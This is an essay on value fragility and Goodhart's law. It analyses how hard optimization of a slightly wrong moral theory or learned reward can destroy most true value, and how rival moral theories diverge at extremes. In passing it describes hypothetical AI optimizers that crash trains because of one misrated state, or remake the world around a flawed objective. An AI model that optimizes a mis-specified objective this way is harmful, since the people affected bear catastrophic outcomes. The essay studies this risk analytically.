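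A civilization is in this last position if it divides a fixed stock of resources between two goods, X and Y, and a unit of either takes one unit of resources, because each extra unit of X then means one less unit of Y. If true value is X + 2Y and the civilization maximizes 2X + Y, it spends everything on X and gets half the value it could have had. In ordinary life the same two theories might seldom conflict, because rich and peaceful societies tend to have more of most good things than poor and violent ones. Denver could find better bullets for much the same reason. An optimizer makes all such improvements first, which leaves only trade-offs, where a difference in weights matters most. So if a rough set of weights does well at choosing among existing students or bullets, that is only weak evidence that it would do well when someone designs the options.

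Slightly wrong weights have moderate consequences. If true value is X + Y and the theory's formula is 1.01X + Y, the civilization replaces all of Y with an equal amount of X and loses no value. The worst cases come from errors that are large in a few places.

### A rare experience that scores slightly too high

Suppose a theory correctly scores rich lives at 1.00 per unit of resources, but scores a rare kind of trance at 1.01 when it is worth nothing. Today, 0.1% of the world's resources go to producing the trance. The theory's average error is then about 0.001 per unit, so it overstates the value of today's world by about 0.1%. Someone who checked the theory against 100 randomly chosen units would have a 90% chance of finding no error.

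An optimizer that can put resources to any use will put all of them into the trance, because 1.01 is more than 1.00. The world is then 1% better by the adopted theory, but its true value has fallen from 0.999 to zero.

Neither of the earlier guarantees helps. The 2ε bound still holds, but the largest error, ε, is 1.01, so the bound only limits the loss to 2.02, when the most that can be lost is 1.00. The result for rounded peaks doesn't apply because true value falls in a straight line as the trance takes over. The point with the highest value under the adopted theory is at the opposite end of that line from the best one.

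If the theory scored the trance at 0.99, its error would be almost as large, but the optimizer would eliminate the trance and true value would rise to 1.00, because even a large mistake about an outcome is harmless if that outcome never ranks first. If something limited the trance to 1% of all resources, the loss would be 1%, which supports Turner's point that fragility depends on the process as well as the theory. Diminishing returns in both the theory and true value would also limit the loss. For example, if the optimizer maximized 1.01√s + √(1 − s), where s is the share of resources spent on the trance, and true value was √(1 − s), it would split the resources almost evenly and keep 70% of the value.

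Unlike the trance, some goods really are almost as valuable as the best one. Suppose lives of scholarship are worth 1.00 per unit and lives of music 0.99, but the theory scores music at 1.01. The optimizer again switches everything, this time to music, and no scholars are left, but only 1% of the value is lost. The two switches might look equally extreme to an observer, since both turn a mixed world into copies of one thing, so the extent of the change doesn't measure the loss either.

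### How few errors are enough

Cross and colleagues prove that an error can be rare and still be fatal. In the simplest version of their model, the world has a finite number of states, and both people and an AI rate each state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a collision. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the collision at 1.0, so it will crash the trains even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings.

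If people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same, a single wrong score is enough to send an optimizer to the worst state. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and an error in the score of one setting would be enough. States that people rate as perfect give some protection, because no score can exceed 1. A disaster wrongly rated at 1 only ties with the perfect states, and the optimizer may still choose one of those. The disaster is certain only if the errors also lower the scores of all the perfect states.

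Cross and colleagues show that in a continuous world, limiting how often the AI may disagree with people does not rule out catastrophe. For any limit above zero, and any tolerance for small disagreements, some AI meets the standard and still steers toward the worst state. Its ratings copy the human ones, except for an added spike at the worst state that is tall enough to be the highest point and so thin that a random check will almost never hit it.

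*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* concedes that such a spike is not a natural mistake. Estimating the odds of such a mistake requires an assumption about which errors are more likely. One obvious assumption is that simpler theories are more likely, but a theory's simplicity depends on the formal language it is written in, and the right choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or low as one likes.

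The trance is a less contrived spike. If a theory draws the boundary of valuable experience slightly wrong, it may include the trance by accident. It would then score the trance by the same rule as everything else inside the boundary, and the score may be very high. Boundary errors tend to affect few cases, but the error in each can be as large as the value of a whole life, whereas an error in a weight usually changes every case a little. A civilization therefore has more reason to fear a misplaced boundary than a wrong weight, although the misplaced boundary may be harder to notice.

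### Average error and error at the chosen outcome

A similar problem arises in machine learning, where developers often fit a scoring function to examples and then train an AI to get high scores on it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes an "error-regret mismatch", in which the function has a low average error on the examples but the trained AI does far worse than the best possible. This happens mainly because training changes how often different situations come up, so the examples stop being representative.

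The paper also proves that a low enough average error guarantees a small loss, though the average may have to be very low. An outcome that makes up a share s of the examples contributes s times its own error to the average. If the trance makes up 0.1% of the examples, the average error must be at most 0.00005 to guarantee that the theory misjudges the trance by no more than 0.05. If nobody has ever had an experience, such as the looping one in the hedonium device, s is zero and an average over past experience doesn't limit the theory's error about it.

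The proof of the 2ε bound used the discrepancy at only two outcomes, the chosen one and the best one. Without ε, the same steps give

T(t) − T(a) ≤ D(a) − D(t).

If the theory values the best outcome correctly, then D(t) is zero and the loss is at most the error at the chosen outcome, which is 1.01 for the trance and 0.02 for music. If the theory underrates the best outcome, as it does when it omits friendship, D(t) is negative and the possible loss is larger by the size of that error. The theory's accuracy about all other outcomes doesn't affect the bound. A civilization that wants to know how much it could lose by following its theory should therefore look hardest at the future the theory ranks first, because a long record of accuracy in ordinary cases may be little evidence that the theory is right about that future.

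## Selecting hard on an imperfect measure

A civilization can't know how wrong its theory is about the future it ranks first. It can only treat the error as random and ask what true value to expect from an outcome with a very high score. Goodhart's law concerns the same question. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Writers have since applied his name to several different failures, only some of which are relevant here.

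### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which a moral example can illustrate in each case.

- Regressional: choosing the option with the highest score also selects for error in the score. A charity that funds the best-looking of a thousand proposals will probably fund one whose benefits it has overestimated.
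- Extremal: options with extreme scores may be unlike the ordinary options that made the score seem reliable. Giving every person's interests equal weight works well until someone can make a million copies of himself overnight.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. Just societies tend to have few complaints about injustice, but a government that bans complaining doesn't make its society more just.
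- Adversarial: another agent exploits the score for its own purposes. If a civilization gives resources to whoever suffers most, some people will build machines that only appear to suffer.

The argument about mistaken theories relies on the regressional and extremal variants. It concerns a civilization in full control of the future, so it doesn't require an adversary. The causal variant mostly doesn't apply either, because an ethical theory scores whole histories. If a theory gives too high a score to a history in which the government bans complaining, it is wrong about that kind of outcome.

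Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an extremal failure can happen. In the first, a formula is too simple but fits familiar cases because the terms it leaves out are small there. For example, a theory that values every extra year of life equally may be nearly right about lives of up to a century and badly wrong about a life of a million years. In the second, the relation itself changes at some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It calls the extremal variant harder to anticipate, since an optimizer's behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

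### When errors follow a normal curve

The regressional variant has a simple model. As before, the adopted theory's score is true value plus a discrepancy, A = T + D. The civilization draws n outcomes at random from some baseline and takes the one with the highest A. Suppose that D is independent of T, so that the size of the error tells us nothing about how good the outcome is. Let ε be the standard deviation of D divided by that of T. The correlation between score and true value is then

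ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

Now suppose that T and D both follow normal curves with mean zero, and measure everything in standard deviations of T.

1. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + ε²), which equals 1/ρ.
2. An outcome with score a has an expected true value of a/(1 + ε²), which equals ρ²a.
3. An outcome k standard deviations above average on the theory has a score of k/ρ, so its expected true value is ρ² × k/ρ = ρk.

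Selecting by true value would gain k, so selecting by the theory gains a fraction ρ of that, however strong the selection is.

| Outcome chosen | Gain with perfect selection | Gain at ρ = 0.9 | Gain at ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Best of a million | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Best of a trillion | 7.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

At ρ = 0.9 the civilization gets 90% of the possible gain over an average outcome, whether it searches a hundred futures or a trillion. This graceful degradation doesn't require any limit on the largest error.

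The civilization will still be disappointed, because the outcome will be less good than the theory predicted. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that a share ρ² of the rise in the score is real and 1 − ρ² is error, so at ρ = 0.9 about 19% of the apparent improvement is illusory. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. But the expected disappointment is no reason to choose differently. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes". In this model that means multiplying every score by ρ², which leaves the ranking unchanged.

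El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between score and true value changes as selection narrows to the top-scoring outcomes. For normal distributions, it falls to zero, but extremely slowly. They estimate that it remains substantial until the selected fraction is smaller than about exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is the top 12% at ρ = 0.9 and the top one in 50 billion at ρ = 0.99. Beyond that point, differences in score among the selected outcomes carry little information about which is better. But all of them are still very good, and the expected true value keeps rising with the score.

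When T and D are normally distributed, high scores nearly always come with high true value because extreme errors are so rare. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and an outcome scores 6, a true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6.

### When very large errors are less rare

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Personal fortunes have a heavy tail, while human heights have a thin one. If the true value T and the error D both had a density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴, a true value of 0 with an error of 6 would be 27 times as likely as a true value of 3 with an error of 3. For a score of 60, the all-error combination would be about 60,000 times as likely as an even split. A true value of 60 with no error would be just as likely as the reverse, so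 whether an extreme score mostly reflects true value or error depends on which has the heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several pairs of distributions. In the simplest, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, the borderline between thin and heavy tails. They call the result a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection stops helping but does no harm. If the average error is 0.05, expected true value climbs to about 0.95 as the bar for selection rises, then stays there. An outcome worth 0.9 always needs 0.1 more error to pass than an outcome worth 1. With exponential error, the chance of getting that extra 0.1 is the same however high the bar is, so the mix of outcomes that pass stops changing.

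They find a strong form, in which further selection does harm, if the error follows a power law while true value stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the error is always at least 0.05 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.05/x)³. The theory's correlation with true value is then about 0.99. For a bar m above 1.05, the outcomes that pass have an expected true value of m/(2m − 1), which falls toward one half as m rises.

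| Outcomes kept | Expected true value |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.94 |
| Top 4% | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.84 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 |
| Top 1 in a million | 0.55 |

With a bar of 10, an outcome worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and an outcome worth 0 needs at least 10. The better outcome is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. With a bar of 100 the ratio falls to 1.03, so the best outcomes lose almost all their advantage. Among the outcomes that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher, because a power-law error that exceeds a high minimum usually exceeds it by a lot, and the excess grows with the minimum. With a bar of 10, the passing outcomes worth 0 have an average score of 15, and those worth 1 average 14.5.

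El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from cases like these, that the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). This is about the top 49% at ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% at ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A civilization that wanted the best future in a trillion would need a correlation within about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of perfect, which no ethical theory will ever have.

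The rule assumes errors with thick tails and true value within fixed limits. With normal errors there is no such limit on selection. Even in the example above the rule is cautious, since it stops at the top 14% while true value peaks near the top 4%. If true value also follows a power law, selection becomes harmful much later or never. When true value has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between the theory's scores and true value rises toward 1 among the top outcomes, so harder optimization works better. When the error has the heavier tail, selection eventually becomes harmful, but in one of their simulations this began only around the top one in 4 million, whereas the rule would have stopped at one in 256.

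El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The measure used the right formula for the user's satisfaction but underestimated how quickly tastes drift, and its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and selected the one with the highest measured satisfaction. It scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They present this result as only suggestive, and the parameter was wrong by a factor of ten, which is not a slight mistake. But the simulation shows how a single wrong parameter can produce a heavy-tailed error that wasn't built in.

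*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives more general conditions, again assuming that error and true value are independent. Suppose the error has a well-behaved heavy tail, such as a power law or a log-normal curve, and extreme true values become rare faster than equally extreme errors, by more than a linear factor. Then, as the bar rises without limit, the expected true value of the selected outcomes falls to that of an average outcome. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, selection raises expected true value without limit.

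Independence also guarantees that selection never does worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix, has a short proof. If the error is x, passing a bar of t requires a true value of at least t − x, and learning that the true value is above some minimum cannot lower one's estimate of it. This holds for every x, so it holds on average. This is why the values in the table above never fall below 0.50.

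How bad an average outcome is depends on the options being searched. A charity that picks an average proposal has wasted its effort but done no great harm, whereas a civilization that searches all possible arrangements of matter and picks an average one ends up with a nearly worthless universe.

### When errors depend on true value

An ethical theory's errors are unlikely to be independent of true value. The hedonists' definition of pleasure, for example, fails for exactly the kind of experience that lacks an important good. Without independence, even thin-tailed and unbiased errors can make selection fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed and the theory is exactly right about every outcome more than one standard deviation from the average. For the middling outcomes, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and twice the standard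 deviation of true value. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling outcomes that the theory greatly overrates. However strong the selection, its result can't be much better than one standard deviation above average, although far better outcomes exist and the theory scores them correctly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, which they call infinite, where expected true value falls without limit as selection grows stronger. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have the same variance everywhere, so the theory would pass the most obvious tests for bias. But the errors have slightly heavier tails for worse outcomes, so the very highest scores come from the worst outcomes.

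Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence between true value and error. If the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than error, optimizing the theory still raises true value without limit, whatever the correlation between them. They call this case benign. The earlier result also still holds for any jointly normal pair. Selection gains a fraction ρ of what perfect selection would gain, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value.

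Their other case combines a heavy-tailed error with a true value that can't go below zero, and links them so that large errors go with low true value. Selecting hard then drives true value to zero. They reserve "strong" for this result, so the example in the table, which levels off at 0.50, would count as weak in their terms. Lighter tails make the fall faster, because in this model the rarer an error of a given size is, the lower the true value that goes with it. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², a bar of 10 leaves an expected true value of about 1/100. If the probability is 1/x⁴, it leaves about 1/10,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi built the example to show that the dependence between error and true value matters, and they don't argue that real errors take this form.

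### The extremal argument

In Carlsmith's reconstruction, the general argument for value fragility is that the theory's measure stops correlating with true value outside the familiar range, so one should expect the future the theory ranks highest to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. This argument doesn't depend on any particular curve.

Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming independent errors with heavy tails. Carlsmith's version needs a different reason why the correlation would disappear entirely rather than fall from, for example, 0.9 to 0.5. In the normal model, even a correlation of 0.5 gives half the possible gain.

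There is also a gap between a correlation that disappears among extreme outcomes and a result no better than random. Suppose a theory scores an experience by its intensity x, and everyone so far has had experiences with an intensity between 0 and 1. The optimizer raises the intensity to 100. Here are two formulas for true value that stay within 5% of the theory's score throughout the familiar range:

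- If true value is x − x²/20, the new experience is worth −400, which is far worse than nothing.
- If true value is 20 × (1 − e^(−x/20)), it is worth 19.9, when the most any experience could be worth is 20.

With the formula that levels off, extra intensity eventually adds almost nothing to the score, so the score is almost no help in ranking very intense experiences. Yet the optimizer has still produced a nearly perfect experience. We can't tell from the familiar range which formula is right, but neither leads to anything like a random outcome.

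The top-scoring future is also far from random in a more basic way, since the hedonists' best universe consists almost entirely of minds and a random arrangement of matter contains none. Optimization secures the valuable features that the theory correctly includes, and leaves only the features it omits to chance or to competition for resources. How much value is lost depends on whether the omitted features are essential or only add to the total.

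*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the closest formal version of the argument. It first distinguishes random behaviour from the optimization of a random objective. A humanoid robot that sends random signals to its joints falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen function of its camera images would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose value is below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

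They then ask how much information an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. Their first theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing how good one outcome is tells nothing about any other. It also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether anyone can bring it about. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so naming one good outcome is not enough. The objective needs something like a long list of them, in the hope that at least one will be within reach. If no single outcome has more than a probability q of being attainable, the information required is at least

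(1/q) × K bits,

where K grows with the gap between the acceptable level of value and the value of optimizing an unrelated objective. Suppose acceptable means 0.5, an unrelated objective yields about 0.001, and q is one in a billion. K is then about 4 bits, and the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A long book of moral philosophy takes up about a megabyte.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, moral philosophy would be impossible, because no judgment about a familiar case would bear on an unfamiliar one. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes form groups. Outcomes within a group are equally good, and the values of different groups are independent. The same bound holds, with q now the probability of being able to reach a given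 group. They argue that this probability may be just as small, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

But ethical theories also generalize across groups. Someone who knows that agony is bad in humans has good reason to think it is bad in dogs, and probably in a mind unlike any that has existed so far. If value follows a few rules of this kind, a short theory can score every possible outcome correctly without a list. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work. Their theorems make a strong case that an optimizer will go wrong where familiar cases provide no information about unfamiliar ones, but the two sides disagree about whether morality is like that.

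### The tail of moral error

Errors in a theory's weights probably have fairly thin tails, since they change most scores only a little. Misplaced boundaries, which cause rare but large errors, are more worrying. Errors that multiply also tend to produce log-normal distributions, which have heavy tails. For log-normal errors and a true value between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations suggest that true value rises, falls and then rises again as selection strengthens. They have not proved this, and they warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

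On theories that are linear in resources, the size of a future gives both true value and error a heavy tail. Spreading a way of life across a billion galaxies multiplies both its true value per galaxy and the theory's error per galaxy by a billion. The two tails are therefore equally heavy and not independent, so the model that treats value and error as independent is a poor guide here. With a fixed number of galaxies, the optimizer looks for the use with the highest score per galaxy, so the result depends on how large the errors per galaxy are compared with the real differences in value per galaxy.

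The theory's scores might also stay moderate while true value has long tails in both directions, a possibility El-Mhamdi and Hoang call speculative. The error is A − T, so if A never gets very large, the theory can greatly overestimate an outcome only when that outcome is terrible. The heavy tail of the error is then the heavy tail of possible disasters. Whether hard optimization does harm would depend less on the theory than on whether the worst possible outcomes are more extreme than the best ones.

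Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely because the objective leaves so many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained. But true value can also reach extremes along many dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine which tail is heavier. Their claim that nobody can measure the error's tail is more convincing. The error is the difference between the objective and the true goal, and if people could write down the true goal, they would optimize that instead.

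Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from a few learned AI scoring functions and found mostly thin tails, but these were distributions of scores, not of errors. To measure an ethical theory's errors, someone would have to choose a baseline for sampling possible futures, sample them, and find out how good each one really is. The only available evidence is human judgment, which was already used to build the theory and is least reliable for the strangest futures. The sample would also have to be huge. In the power-law example, an error larger than the whole range of true value occurs once in 8,000 outcomes, so a check of 1,000 outcomes would have an 88% chance of finding none. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that several well-known papers on Goodhart's law don't address the prior question of what kind of model would be informative about the law's most extreme form.

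We can still learn something about large errors without knowing the truth by comparing theories. If two theories on a common scale assign scores to the same outcome that differ by d, at least one of them is wrong about that outcome by d/2 or more.

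## Moral theories that agree in ordinary cases and part in extreme ones

Moral theories mostly agree about everyday life, so comparing them there reveals few large errors. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all think that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that this agreement is a poor guide to what they would do with unlimited power. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer would have everyone sing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

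The title refers to the statistical fact that the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms, even though grip strength and arm strength are correlated. Alexander sees the same pattern in research on happiness. Scandinavia comes first if researchers ask people to rate their lives from worst possible to best possible, Latin America if they ask about positive emotions, and Africa if they ask about meaning. A child who learns the word "happy" from examples like a happy millionaire with a loving family and an unhappy prisoner in chronic pain could be learning any of these concepts. Two people who learned different ones will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and may disagree only when they compare Costa Rica with Finland.

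The divergence in these examples is as mild as in the previous section's normal model, because the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms. Alexander recognizes that moral theories diverge more sharply. To the believer, a universe of euphoric nerve tissue is an abomination, nowhere near second best. Alexander therefore compares moral theories to train lines on a map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, after which the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Someone who had only travelled on the shared track couldn't tell which line they were on.

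### Why the agreement ends

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to fitting a curve. Many functions pass through the same finite set of points and take wildly different values outside their range. Suppose people have firm judgments about five cases, x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in each case the value is simply x. The theory A(x) = x fits all five, but so does

B(x) = x − 0.01 × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4).

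The two theories never differ by more than 0.04 when x is between 0 and 4, but at x = 10, A gives 10 and B gives −292. Judgments about more cases between 0 and 4 would rule out B. However, someone can construct another rival in the same way for any finite number of cases.

A scientist would choose the straight line because it is simpler. Simplicity helps less in ethics, where "maximize the total" and "maximize the average" are about equally simple. The everyday agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers have already discarded the theories that disagreed with everyday judgment. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that successful accounts of wellbeing match common intuitions about practical cases, and that similar evolutionary and competitive pressures shaped those intuitions in everyone.

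A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), gives a different explanation. Much of the advice that moral theories share concerns means such as health, wealth and autonomy, which people with different goals recommend because they help with almost any goal. Once a civilization has as much of these as it can use, it has to spend its remaining resources on ends. For example, hedonists and people who equate wellbeing with satisfied preferences both want better health care, but a life optimized for pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. On this explanation, the theories can disagree in extreme cases even if nobody has extrapolated badly, because their goals differed from the start.

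### Four comparisons

An objective-list theory holds that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. In ordinary life it gives much the same advice as hedonism, because money, education and health promote both pleasure and the items on the list. With advanced technology, the hedonist would build MacAskill and Moorhouse's "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. The objective-list theorist would prefer people who lead rich lives of striving, understanding and friendship, and might regard the machines as almost worthless. The hedonist would see some value in the rich lives because they are pleasant, but if the machines produce a thousand times as much pleasure per unit of resources, a future of rich lives is worth only a thousandth as much to the hedonist as a future of machines.

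Not every objective-list theorist would reject the machines, since most lists include pleasure. If a theory adds up the items in proportion to their amounts, and pleasure takes the fewest resources to produce, the theory implies that we should build happiness machines. The two theories disagree only if the items on the list are hard to replace, like friendship in the earlier examples. Hedonists might also disagree with one another. Carlsmith asks what would prevent classical utilitarians from splitting, on reflection, into groups with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2".

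Theories of population ethics can agree even more closely in ordinary cases. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts some threshold from each person's welfare before adding, so a life below the threshold counts against the total. If the number of people is fixed, all three rank every option identically, because dividing the total by a fixed number or subtracting a fixed amount from it doesn't change the order. The choice among them would therefore make no difference to a decision about a tax or hospital that left the population unchanged.

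Now suppose a civilization with a million units of resources can choose its population. A person who receives r units has a welfare of √r − 1, so a life with one unit is neutral. The critical level is 2. The last three columns below show each future's score under each view, as a share of the best score possible under that view, with an empty world at zero.

| Best future according to | People | Welfare of each | Total view | Critical-level view | Average view |
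| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | 250,000 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.001 |
| Critical-level view | 27,778 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Average view | 1 | 999 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 1 |

Most of the off-diagonal scores are close to zero, as we would expect if value is fragile. But the critical-level future is mostly great according to the total view, while the total view's future is much worse than an empty world according to the critical-level view.

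Some rival theories also differ less than their definitions suggest. Variable-value views treat extra people roughly as the total view does when the population is small, and as the average view does when it is large. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson fitted two leading versions to plausible facts about how many people ever live and how well their lives go. They also assumed that adding good lives is acceptable in at least one very undemanding case. Under these conditions, both versions were nearly the same as the total view.

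Classical utilitarians count both pleasure and suffering, while strict negative utilitarians count only suffering. Today they agree about curing painful diseases and ending torture. With unlimited power, in Carlsmith's words, one side seeks "Bliss" and the other "Nothingness". A classical utilitarian would see an empty universe as the loss of everything valuable. A strict negative utilitarian would rank it equal to a perfectly blissful one, and would prefer it if the blissful one contained any suffering. If one life in a billion went wrong in a future of 10³⁰ lives, 10²¹ beings would live in agony. The classical utilitarian might consider this negligible, but the negative utilitarian would consider it the worst catastrophe in history.

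The last comparison is between a view that discounts the future by 2% a year and one that doesn't discount at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a million-year future starting in 2100, and an option that improves the next year by some amount but makes every year from 2250 onward worse by half that amount. They say the discounter would accept this option, but the discounted losses come to about 1.2 times the gain, so the discounter would narrowly reject it. If the losses began in 2270, they would come to about 0.8 times the gain, and the discounter would accept. Without discounting, the losses are about 500,000 times the gain.

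To model how this disagreement grows, suppose a civilization has a fixed stock of resources to use over some period, and the value of each year is the square root of the amount used that year. The best plan without discounting spreads the stock evenly over the period, while the best plan with discounting uses more of it early. Each view's best plan achieves the same fraction of the maximum value possible under the other view.

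| Length of the period | Value of each view's best plan according to the other |
| --- | --- |
| 10 years | 99.8% |
| 100 years | 87% |
| 1,000 years | 31% |
| 10,000 years | 10% |
| 1 million years | 1% |

Over a million-year horizon, the discounter uses 99% of the stock in the first 114 years. The two views diverge gradually, whereas Alexander's trains separate at a junction. Neither side would therefore notice a point at which their everyday agreement stopped being a reliable guide.

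### When the judgments themselves conflict

If everyday cases can't separate the theories, philosophers can collect judgments about extreme cases, which is what many thought experiments do. Population ethics has produced a large collection, and no theory fits all of it. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a simple theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius with four conditions:

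- Quality: some population of equally excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.
- Dominance Addition: improving everyone's life and adding more people with good lives doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are much worse off, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equal, even at a level only slightly above the worse-off group's.
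- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Each of the four seems hard to deny, but no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Suppose a life with welfare of 100 is excellent and a life with welfare of 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

1. Start with a population that Quality says exists, for example a million people at 100.
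2. Raise them to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good.
3. Put everyone at 2. If step 2 added enough people, this is again at least as good, by Inequality Aversion.
4. Raise everyone to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.
5. By Quality, the original million people are at least as good as the population in step 4.

The original population would therefore be better than itself, so every theory has to reject a step in this argument. The total view rejects Quality. The average view and the critical-level view above reject Dominance Addition, because the people at 1 lower the average and fall below the critical level. Strict negative utilitarianism rejects Egalitarian Dominance, because it ranks the populations at 2 and 3 equally when nobody suffers in either.

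Rejecting Quality means accepting what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Several philosophers accept it, but *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) shows that doing so does not avoid the impossibility result. Arrhenius replaces Quality with a weaker condition. It says roughly that, for some number of excellent lives and some number of lives of terrible suffering, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still hold this weaker condition.

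Egalitarian Dominance is one of the theorem's five conditions. Three of the others are as follows. A slight benefit to one person must not outweigh arbitrarily many people losing excellent lives. It must be acceptable to make the best-off person slightly worse off to raise enough others to the same level. There must also be some amount of suffering so bad that adding it is never better than adding people with good lives. No theory satisfies all five conditions, even if it treats some populations as incomparable.

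The proof assumes that a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. A theory can satisfy the conditions by denying this and ranking some lives above any number of lesser ones. But later work has proved similar theorems about risky choices without the assumption.

### Whether the theory or the intuition is wrong

Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, and that the theorem challenges the existence of any satisfactory moral theory. He argues that giving up the transitivity of "better than" doesn't help much, because one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, and the result is then a situation where every available act is forbidden.

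The theorem establishes that at least one very strong intuition is false, but not which one. If true value ranks populations at all, the theorem applies to that ranking too, so the correct theory must also violate one of the conditions. Violating a condition therefore can't prove that a theory is wrong, and one of the candidate theories could still be correct. If the total view were true, for example, the mistake would be people's confidence in Quality.

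Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that philosophers should stop using repugnance to choose among theories. The average view seems to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only because the usual definition ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect. In one of their examples, ten people already have terrible lives, each with a welfare of −10. Adding ten people at 9 brings the average to −0.5, while adding 10,000 people at one millionth brings it to about −0.01. The average view therefore ranks adding the 10,000 lives that are barely worth living above adding the ten good ones, and the total view ranks them the other way. Spears and Budolfson prove that every plausible ranking has some implication of this sort, although for theories that give priority to the worst off they have to widen the definition again to include tiny benefits to existing people.

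Spears and Budolfson's result removes an easy argument against the total view, but a repugnant implication still does harm only if it affects which outcome ranks first. The average view's mistake about the ten miserable people would never arise in a civilization that could make them happy. Spears and Budolfson also quote a warning from other economists against judging theories by extreme cases that have little bearing on policy. That is good advice for a government choosing a climate policy, where they expect several theories to agree in practice. It is less useful to a civilization deciding what to do with every galaxy it can reach, because it would be choosing among extreme cases.

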